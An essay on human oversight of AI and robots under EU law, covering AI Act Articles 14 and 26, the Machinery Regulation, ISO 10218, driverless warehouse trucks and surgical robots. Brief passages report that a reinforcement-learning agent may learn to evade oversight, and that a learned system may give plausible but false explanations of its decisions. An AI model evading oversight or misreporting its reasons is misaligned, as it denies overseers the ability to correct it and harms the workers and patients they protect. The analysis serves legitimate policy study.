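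The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is a broad power when the system only gives advice, but a physical action may be impossible to reverse. The maker of a bone-milling robot presumably does not have to provide for reversal, because the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

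Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button alone therefore seems to be enough, even if the overseer cannot redirect the machine partway through a task. But the system has to halt "in a safe state", and a surgical arm that froze with its cutter against an artery would not be in one. The article does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it is for each machine.

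The Act requires an additional check for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which makes each of them a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. The second reviewer also causes the system to lose more correct matches. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, only 81% get through. In practice, the reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both look at the same blurred picture and know that the software has found a match. The reduction in false matches will then be smaller than calculated.

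EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can get someone arrested or turned away at a border, so the waiver removes the protection from some of the people who need it most.

### The deployer's choice of overseer

Because a provider cannot control who will operate a system's stop button, Article 26 gives deployers duties of their own. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for practitioners, summarises the article's second paragraph as requiring deployers to choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system and to give them the necessary support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

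*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, criticised the Commission's proposal for its lack of emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. Article 26 partly addresses this by specifying what kind of person should oversee the system. It does not specify how many systems one person may watch, how long a shift may last or how often the person must practise doing the task without the machine.

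The requirement of authority is useful because it rules out an overseer who must phone a manager before stopping anything. It is less clear whether the requirement protects an overseer whose employer dislikes interruptions. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an employer demands a report every time someone overrules the system. That employer might still be able to argue that staff had the authority to overrule it.

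### No ceiling, no response time and no test

Articles 14 and 26 address four of the five conditions for a usable override, but not the time to act. A provider could supply a reliable stop button and a clear warning that appears half a second before the harm. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee such a machine effectively, but neither article sets a minimum time to act, in general or for particular kinds of machine, that would support the objection.

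The article also sets no maximum level of autonomy. More autonomous systems need more oversight, but a manufacturer may build a robot that performs an entire operation by itself if a surgeon can still oversee it effectively. This condition could indirectly limit autonomy, since nobody could lawfully sell a high-risk system that was too fast or complicated to oversee.

The condition matters most for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of actions with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If that is right, regulators can keep such agents off the market under the existing law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues instead that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited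 to systems meant to run largely by themselves. On this view, a provider might be able to comply formally by supplying a dashboard that nobody can follow.

Nannini and colleagues also list the risk that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, will come to evade oversight. This is a practical version of the problem in the off-switch game. Article 14 deals with this risk only indirectly, by requiring that overseers be able to detect anomalies.

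The largest gap is that the Act has no test of whether oversight is effective. Baum and Laux think a threshold is difficult to set because there is no agreement on how safe is safe enough, and because effectiveness depends on the combination of technology, individual overseer and workplace. The same stop button might be effective in one hospital and useless in another where the surgeon is also training a junior colleague.

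A deployer could still measure part of this by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches. An overseer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. People also watch more carefully when they expect a test, and surgeons would have to be tested on a simulator because nobody can plant errors in a real operation. Even so, a provider who has run such a test has some evidence that the oversight works.

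### The standard, the guidance and the delay

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can build. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. Both organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

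The EU then postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures as reasons. Parliament had passed the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

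Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems (those in Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Most AI in surgical robots would come under the 2028 date.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers systems already on the market before a cut-off date, which the draft gives as 2 August 2026, only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older robot that never has to meet Article 14.

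The Omnibus changed where Articles 14 and 26 apply but kept their wording. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in certain products if the law on those products already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime. Aircraft and road vehicles were already outside it, so the rules on a pilot's or remote supervisor's override come mainly from other legislation.

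Another amendment relaxed Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary training under Article 26, so the change mainly affects other staff who work with the machine. In an operating theatre, these could include a nurse who notices a problem before the surgeon does.

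Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Earlier in 2026 it shared a draft with logging and transparency. The German standards body, DIN, published the new draft on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes headings on several matters that Article 14 leaves open, such as the time available to react, overload, and testing for automation bias. One heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to act too fast for a person to use a stop button in time.

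The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system into a safe state. These categories could help a manufacturer choose suitable oversight for its machine. A milling robot needs someone to watch it continuously, while retrospective review could be enough for a program that sorts applications. But BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's entry for the same draft, describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a response time for surgery.

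As of October 2026, the only harmonised standard to have appeared for high-risk systems covered quality management. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary procedure for delayed drafts that skips the final vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. Any comments then go into the next edition. If the draft standard on oversight follows this procedure, its first edition could appear sooner but without corrections that reviewers have already suggested.

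The Commission's advice is also incomplete. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for later guidelines. The Commission had planned to develop those during 2026, according to a list in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own *Human oversight guideline*. Such guidance can help a manufacturer plan, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what "effectively" means in Article 14.

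### A person who approves and a person who is ready to intervene

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. It belongs to the person affected by the decision, such as a loan applicant, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a duty on the company that makes the system. Article 22 also has little to do with a robot arm, which can injure someone without making this kind of decision about them.

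Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to take part in the decision process. An organisation can appear to comply by having an employee click "approve" on every case, even if the employee never disagrees with the machine. Data protection authorities hold that token involvement does not count, but the article sets no standard for the employee's competence or preparation that they could apply.

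Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a human overseer, whom they define as someone systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer does not have to take part in every decision. Baum and Laux argue that such a person may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision but does so without thinking.

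The argument is conceptual and is presented without an experimental test. A made-up example shows what it depends on. Suppose a lender's software makes 400 decisions a day and four of them are wrong. An employee who must approve each one in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds per case. If the employee catches a quarter of the errors at that speed, they stop one of the four.

Suppose instead that the software issues its decisions by default but flags 20 doubtful ones. The employee now has 24 minutes for each flagged case and catches 80% of the errors among them. The employee stops 2.4 errors on average if the flagged cases include three of the four errors, but only 0.8, fewer than before, if they include one. With these figures, this arrangement stops more errors than the earlier one only if the software flags more than about 31% of its own errors. The lender could find out whether it does by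 checking a random sample of the unflagged cases.

Mandatory approval still has the advantage that no decision takes effect if the employee falls ill or is called away, whereas a system that runs by default continues unsupervised. For irreversible actions, it therefore makes sense to require approval and also let the professional stop the system. With the knee robot, for example, the surgeon must approve the plan and can then stop the milling.

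That combination requires the surgeon to check a process they have already taken part in, which Baum and Laux warn can create conflicts of interest and encourage automation bias. A surgeon who approved a plan may be slow to accept that it was wrong. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent could review patterns across many operations, and that the system could show when the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

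They also describe a surgeon who works through an augmented-reality display that combines earlier scans, live sensor data and the software's classification of tissue. The display shows boundaries the surgeon could not otherwise see. But if the software draws a boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon may have no other view to compare it with. Such a surgeon has every formal power in Article 14 but cannot check the most important part of the system. A provider could reduce the problem by letting the surgeon switch the overlay off, or by displaying how uncertain each boundary is.

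### Green's objection that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes a broader case against rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make matters worse, because they let governments adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm while reassuring the public that a person is in charge. They also shift responsibility from those who chose the algorithm to the staff who have to use it.

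Green's experiments support the first part. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and in some cases made them worse or less fair, even though people had the final say. This evidence is most relevant to officials who receive a score and have little else to go on. A surgeon who can see a cutter approaching soft tissue has better information than those officials, but not about a registration error.

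The Act partly answers the second part of Green's criticism, because a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions. A recruitment program that ranks candidates remains high-risk even if a manager makes every final choice, and its provider must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. The Act exempts some programs that do only minor or preparatory work, but it does so because they have little influence on the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rule, so Green's criticism applies more strongly there.

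Green would keep people in these decisions, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the system. Article 27 of the Act has a similar requirement. Public bodies and some other deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it and describe their oversight measures, but they do not have to show that the measures work or obtain public approval. Requiring evidence from tests with planted errors would bring the Act closer to Green's proposal and would be much easier to add than public approval of each system.

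### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

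One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that they made mistakes but points out that years of automated flight had given them little practice, and that the automation handed over control when conditions were already confusing.

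The legal scholar Melanie Fink calls an overseer in this position a "liability sponge", someone who bears legal responsibility for failures they could not have prevented. Article 14 could make the problem worse. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, so after an accident it could produce the training material and argue that the surgeon had been warned. The surgeon would then look more careless for having trusted the robot, although a warning does little to help anyone notice a hidden error.

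The main reply is that the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. If a surgeon had no realistic chance to intervene, that is evidence that the manufacturer failed to build a robot that could be overseen effectively or that the hospital failed to support the surgeon. This argument works only if regulators and courts ask whether the override was usable before they ask why nobody used it.

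Liability law also gives the overseer some protection. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Another person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a patient can claim the full amount from the maker of a defective robot even if the surgeon reacted too slowly.

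But the patient can also sue the surgeon or hospital under national law, and a prosecutor can still charge an individual. Froomkin and colleagues worried that doctors would face legal risk for overruling a machine with a better record. Doctors could also be blamed for not overruling it when it was wrong. To judge either decision fairly, a court would need to know what the doctor could see and how long they had to respond. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not specifically require a record of what was on the overseer's screen.

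## Industrial and mobile robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU regulates factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks mainly as machinery. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive as the source of these rules. It lists the safety requirements a machine must meet before its manufacturer sells it in the EU, and some are more concrete than those in the AI Act. For example, a robot that learns must stay within a defined space, and a person who supervises a driverless truck remotely may give it only a few kinds of order.

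The old directive assumed that a mobile machine had a driver, who rode on it, walked beside it or steered it by remote control. It set no requirements for driverless machines, as the European Commission pointed out in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Commission was also concerned that manufacturers might be unable to fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product went on sale.

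The new regulation covers most powered equipment with moving parts but excludes aircraft, ships, trains, approved road vehicles and farm tractors. It generally does cover machinery mounted on them, except machinery on board seagoing ships. A purpose-built weeding robot would fall under the regulation, while a tractor with a self-driving system would normally come under the tractor rules. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market before the start date may stay on sale, so the new requirements will reach workplaces only as employers buy newer machines.

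### Limits on machines that learn

The main limits on autonomy are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which deals with control systems. It adds duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term. It could cover only machines that keep learning after the sale, or any machine whose behaviour comes from training, even if the manufacturer froze the software before delivery. The narrower interpretation would make the duties easy to avoid, since manufacturers can often freeze the software. Intertek thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

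The control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond "its defined task and movement space". How strict this limit is depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task. A robot that loads pallets in one corner of a factory has a narrow task, and an engineer can check its movement space by measuring where the arm can reach. The limit is much weaker for a humanoid robot sold for general warehouse work, because almost anything it does there could count as part of the task.

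The Regulation also prohibits the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot may learn to grip parcels better, for instance, but not to exceed the safe speed near people. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is intended to evolve. Unforeseen hazards are left to other protections.

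The control system must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. Such a record might show that a truck's software had classified a crouching worker as a box. The regulation requires the record only to demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision does not entitle an injured worker to see it. A separate log of interventions and new versions of the safety software runs for five years after each upload. An investigator who starts two years after an accident could therefore find out which version was running, but the data on its decisions might no longer exist.

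### Two meanings of "correct"

The remaining duty for self-evolving machines is that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery" to maintain its inherent safety. The provision does not specify who must be able to correct the machine or how.

A robot stacking pallets might gradually learn a faster path that stays within its permitted space but swings the load closer to a walkway. If correction means intervening during operation, a worker who notices this must be able to move the arm's path away from the walkway while the robot is working. If it means later repair or reprogramming, a technician must be able to restore earlier software or retrain the robot.

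The phrase "at all times" supports reading the regulation as requiring that intervention be possible during operation. The regulation also deals with stopping separately, which supports the same reading because it suggests that correction has to involve more than a stop button.

But the provision refers to correcting the machinery, not its actions, and to maintaining its inherent safety. Elsewhere, Annex III requires manufacturers to attempt inherently safe design before adding guards or warnings, so inherent safety seems to be a property of the machine itself. A worker who overrides one movement does not restore that property, because the robot will take the same path on its next cycle. Annex III also requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. Its rules for driverless mobile machines prevent a remote supervisor from redirecting them in most ways, which would be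 odd if every learning machine had to accept redirection at any moment.

The repair reading therefore fits the text better, although "at all times" should rule out a machine that only its maker can correct, at a yearly service. A sensible compromise would require that someone can stop the machine immediately and that someone can change its behaviour before it runs again. Stopping a machine that learns is not enough, because the same fault would return when it restarts.

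This would still be demanding for manufacturers, because retraining a neural network to remove one fault can introduce others. They would probably need to keep earlier versions that they know are safe. Restoring one is more predictable than retraining, but the robot loses anything useful it has learned since. On this interpretation, the power to correct the robot belongs mainly to technicians and software engineers, while the worker beside it can only stop it.

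Official guidance does not settle the question. The *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance-software firm IBF Solutions (updated November 2026), describes the first chapters of the Commission's guide. The part on section 1.2.1 covers only resistance to outside influences, including cyberattacks, and the log of software versions. The Commission confirmed that its guide will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). During that meeting's discussion of seat belts, national representatives warned that courts would follow the legal text over an interpretation in the guide.

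### Stopping a machine without watching it all day

Under section 1.2.4.3 of the EU Machinery Regulation, a machine must have at least one emergency stop that people can see easily and reach quickly. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines, as well as those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Stop commands take priority over start commands, and a power cut or lost network connection must not prevent a machine from carrying out a stop command it has already received.

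If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Two people therefore cannot steer the same robot at once, but either can halt it. The law thus requires less authority to stop a robot than to direct it, which fits Murphy and Woods's idea that robots should respond to people according to their roles.

Under the regulation, the emergency stop must be a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them". The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards through the design, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn them about any risk that is left.

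Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to consider a list of principles for reducing operators' fatigue and stress, including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Designers are to apply this principle as far as possible, but it is not an absolute ban. It still counts against any design that is safe only if someone watches a screen for a whole shift. The AI Act sets no limit on how long an overseer must concentrate.

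Under the same list, self-evolving machines should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions. They should also communicate what they are going to do and why in a way that operators can understand. A mobile robot could project its next turn onto the floor, giving a worker time to step aside or press stop before the movement starts. Explaining why is harder, because a learned system can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what actually caused its decision, and a worker who believes it may be less likely to intervene.

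A general proviso in Annex III weakens all these requirements. They are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them as far as possible. This is reasonable for old problems such as noise, which no engineer can remove completely from a saw. For machines that learn, it means that a manufacturer might sell a robot with behaviour that nobody can reliably correct, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to do better. That excuse becomes weaker as methods of correction improve, but if robots' abilities improve faster than those methods, the proviso will excuse more and more. The annex has no rule that limits a machine's autonomy until adequate methods exist.

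### Stops and modes in ISO 10218

Technical standards turn such requirements into numerical limits and specific controls. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers when someone comes too close. An emergency stop must cut power to the motors, either at once or after controlled braking. After a protective stop, the robot may keep its power if a safety function checks that it stays still.

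The robot's operating mode determines how close a person may be. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program by itself while the safeguards protect people. In reduced-speed manual mode, a technician may stand inside the guarded area to teach or test the robot, but the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds an enabling switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician releases the switch or clenches it, as a frightened person might.

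The speed limit gives the technician time to react. If the technician takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time, while one moving at two metres per second travels a metre. The AI Act sets no minimum time for an overseer to act, but here a standard provides time by limiting the robot's speed.

Under section 1.2.5 of the Machinery Regulation, if a machine must run with a guard open, the selected mode must allow dangerous functions only in reduced-risk conditions and only while someone holds the control. The emergency stop overrides any mode the operator selects.

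Following an existing standard may not be enough for a robot that learns. According to the European Commission's minutes, experts have been reviewing around 670 standards from the old directive and will add restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. France also objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, because it would accept alternatives where guards are impractical, while the regulation seems to require physical barriers. The disagreement matters most for robots that work among people, since they cannot be fenced off.

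### A driverless truck and its supervisor

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its working area without constant interaction with an operator. One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse. A supervisor may monitor the machine remotely through a supervisory function, a device that delivers information and alerts and transmits a limited set of orders.

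The manufacturer must address the risk of the truck hitting someone before it sets off. Under section 3.3.3, the truck can operate in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, carry sensors that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. A warehouse can fence off an aisle, but a weeding robot would usually depend on its sensors because a farmer can rarely fence a whole field against walkers and dogs.

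The truck cannot operate unless the supervisory function is active, so a lost connection should stop it, and the stop must not create a hazard. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, because the regulation defines this kind of surveillance as non-permanent. In Baum and Laux's terms, the connection acts as a gate and the supervisor as a switch. A weeding robot in a valley with a poor mobile signal might stand idle for much of the day, even if its sensors work perfectly.

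Suppose a fallen pallet blocks the aisle. The truck stops and alerts the supervisor, who must receive a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position. Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor can then only stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state. The system must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working.

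Read literally, that condition also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose camera had failed would be unable to stop the truck remotely, even though stopping would be the cautious choice. A manufacturer could avoid this by treating a failed camera as a loss of the supervisory function, which would halt the truck automatically.

The rules on stopping have another gap. Section 3.3.3 exempts a mobile machine's travelling function from the general rules in section 1.2.4, including the one on emergency stops. The separate braking requirements for travelling give a driver the power to slow down and stop, but the truck has no driver. A robot arm mounted on the truck would still need an emergency stop. To stop the truck itself, a worker in the aisle has to rely on its sensors or on a stop button the manufacturer has chosen to fit.

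The regulation sets no maximum number of trucks per supervisor. If each truck needs help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, a supervisor with 20 trucks receives ten requests an hour and spends half the time on them. With 40 trucks, the requests fill the entire hour, and any irregularity creates a growing backlog. Trucks stop before they request help, so the delay mostly costs the warehouse money. The overload becomes dangerous if a truck fails to detect a problem, because the supervisor is too busy to notice it.

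### Why the law also limits the supervisor

If the supervisor orders the truck to drive to a safe bay while a worker is kneeling in its path, the truck must still stop for the worker. Under section 3.3, its control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is following remote orders.

A remote supervisor knows less about the truck's surroundings than someone standing beside it. The camera may not show a person behind a rack, and the supervisor may have been dealing with another vehicle seconds earlier. The truck's sensors continuously monitor the area around it. If the supervisor could switch off the protection they provide, a hasty order could injure a worker who had no say in it.

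The limits also separate a supervisor from a driver. Someone who steers a machine by remote control counts as its driver, and different rules apply. For example, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. A supervisor who could steer at will would be doing a driver's job without those protections. Limiting the supervisor to a few permitted orders also gives an intruder fewer commands to misuse.

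These limits are a problem when the machine is wrong. If the sensors register a loose plastic sheet as a person, the supervisor may see at once that the way is clear but cannot order the truck through. Murphy and Woods would let an operator override a robot's protective reflex with an explicit order. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a surgeon to be able to override a robot that corrects the surgeon's movements. That power is safer with a surgeon, who is in the room and can see the patient, than with someone watching a warehouse on a screen.

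The supervisory rules apply only to the autonomous mode, so a manufacturer can also provide a manual mode. A worker could then walk to the truck, see that the obstacle is only plastic, and drive the truck past it under the rules for drivers. This takes longer than a remote order but gives full control to the person who can best judge the danger. Remote supervisors of driverless cars work under separate road-traffic rules.

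### Who checks the machine

An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a camera system that learns to detect people near a robot. If the system is built into a larger machine, this requirement covers only that system. When learning software plans a robot's movements but performs no safety function, the manufacturer can usually assess compliance itself, including whether anyone can correct the robot.

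Several industry associations asked the Commission in 2025 to postpone the independent assessments until at least 24 months after its guide explained the AI provisions. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that they feared inconsistent interpretations. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the guide was already late, so the assessments might never start, and that notified bodies could gain accreditation without harmonised standards. In early 2026 the associations left the request out of an updated paper without giving a reason.

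ETUC had a good argument against making a safety check depend on a document with no deadline. Its claim that the regulation already clearly defines the affected machines is less convincing. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the guide in April 2026. By November, the guide's chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval, and its chapter on autonomous mobile machinery was unfinished.

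The regulation does not apply yet, so nobody can say whether its rules prevent accidents. The European Commission has commissioned a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, but the contractor reported that national data are inconsistent and contain little detail. The minutes mention no plan to record whether anyone tried to stop the machine, which researchers would need to know to evaluate the emergency stop.

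### Moving the AI Act's requirements into machinery law

Until July 2026, AI that performed a safety function in a machine was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. Article 3 of the Omnibus requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The acts are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

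The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This is stricter than its corresponding change for aviation, which only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

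The argument for the move is that two overlapping laws would burden manufacturers without making machines safer. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law. A single set of rules can also reflect how machines differ from software that sorts job applications. For example, the safe state for a robot arm might depend on whether it is holding a heavy load.

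The argument that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation duplicate each other is weaker than it first appears. When the European Commission proposed the machinery law in 2021, it already planned a single assessment under that law, covering both a machine and its AI. The Omnibus states in one recital that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but in another that applying it alongside the Machinery Regulation might lead to overlaps. The two statements are compatible only if the overlap lies in how authorities and manufacturers apply the laws, and clearer guidance might have solved that.

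*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP points out that the amendment's effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Parliament and the Council can reject such an act but cannot amend it, so the Commission now has more influence over how human oversight of machines will work.

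The move also leaves out the deployer's duties to choose and support overseers, because Article 26 of the AI Act is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. The Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design machines and leaves rules on their use in workplaces to the member states. Even if a robot has an excellent stop function, the duty to train its user therefore depends on national and EU laws on worker safety.

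The Commission will have to fit Article 14 into Annex III, which treats human control differently. Article 14 relies on an overseer who monitors and intervenes, whereas Annex III discourages prolonged monitoring and lets a truck's supervisor give only a few orders. Article 14 is flexible enough to accommodate this, but if the Commission copied its wording unchanged, manufacturers would not know whether a supervisor must also be able to overrule a truck's sensors. The delegated acts would be a good place to settle this and to define what correcting a machine means.

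The existing rules on self-evolving machines will apply from January 2027, well before the additions. In the meantime, manufacturers of high-risk AI in machinery can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that they comply, but the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

In August 2026, EUROGIP still described the delegated acts as forthcoming. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline, and earlier to give manufacturers time to redesign their machines.

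## Surgical robots under a surgeon's supervision

The European Parliament took a position on surgical robots years before the EU had a law on AI. Its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017) calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times" (paragraph 3). For surgery, it endorses "supervised autonomy", under which "the initial planning of treatment and the final decision regarding its execution" always remain with a human surgeon (paragraph 33).

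Control at all times would have to include the minutes when the robot is cutting, whereas supervised autonomy in Parliament's sense covers only the plan and the go-ahead, and a surgeon can give both before the robot touches the patient. A literal reading of paragraph 33 would allow a milling robot without a stop button. The term "supervised autonomy" now usually includes the power to intervene during the operation, which is harder to provide.

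Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Its press release of the same day gave 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution was not binding. Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil liability for robots. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and, for the most sophisticated robots, a legal status as "electronic persons".

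The Commission never proposed a robotics directive. Instead, it proposed laws on AI in general, with the AI Act in 2021 and a directive on AI liability in 2022, though it withdrew the directive in 2025. The demand for human control reappeared in Article 14 of the AI Act as a duty to make oversight possible. But the Act does not reserve the surgical plan or the decision to operate for a surgeon.

### One kind of robot at three levels

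Researchers usually rank surgical robots by autonomy, on a scale from level 0 to level 5 that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this scale to sort the surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. The study screened 37,981 database records and identified 49 robots.

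| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not counted |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes decisions during the procedure under supervision | 0 |
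| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The best-known robot at level 1 is the da Vinci, whose instruments follow the surgeon's hands at a console. At level 2, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a treatment map. The robots at level 3 are the TSolution One knee robot, a robot that positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants.

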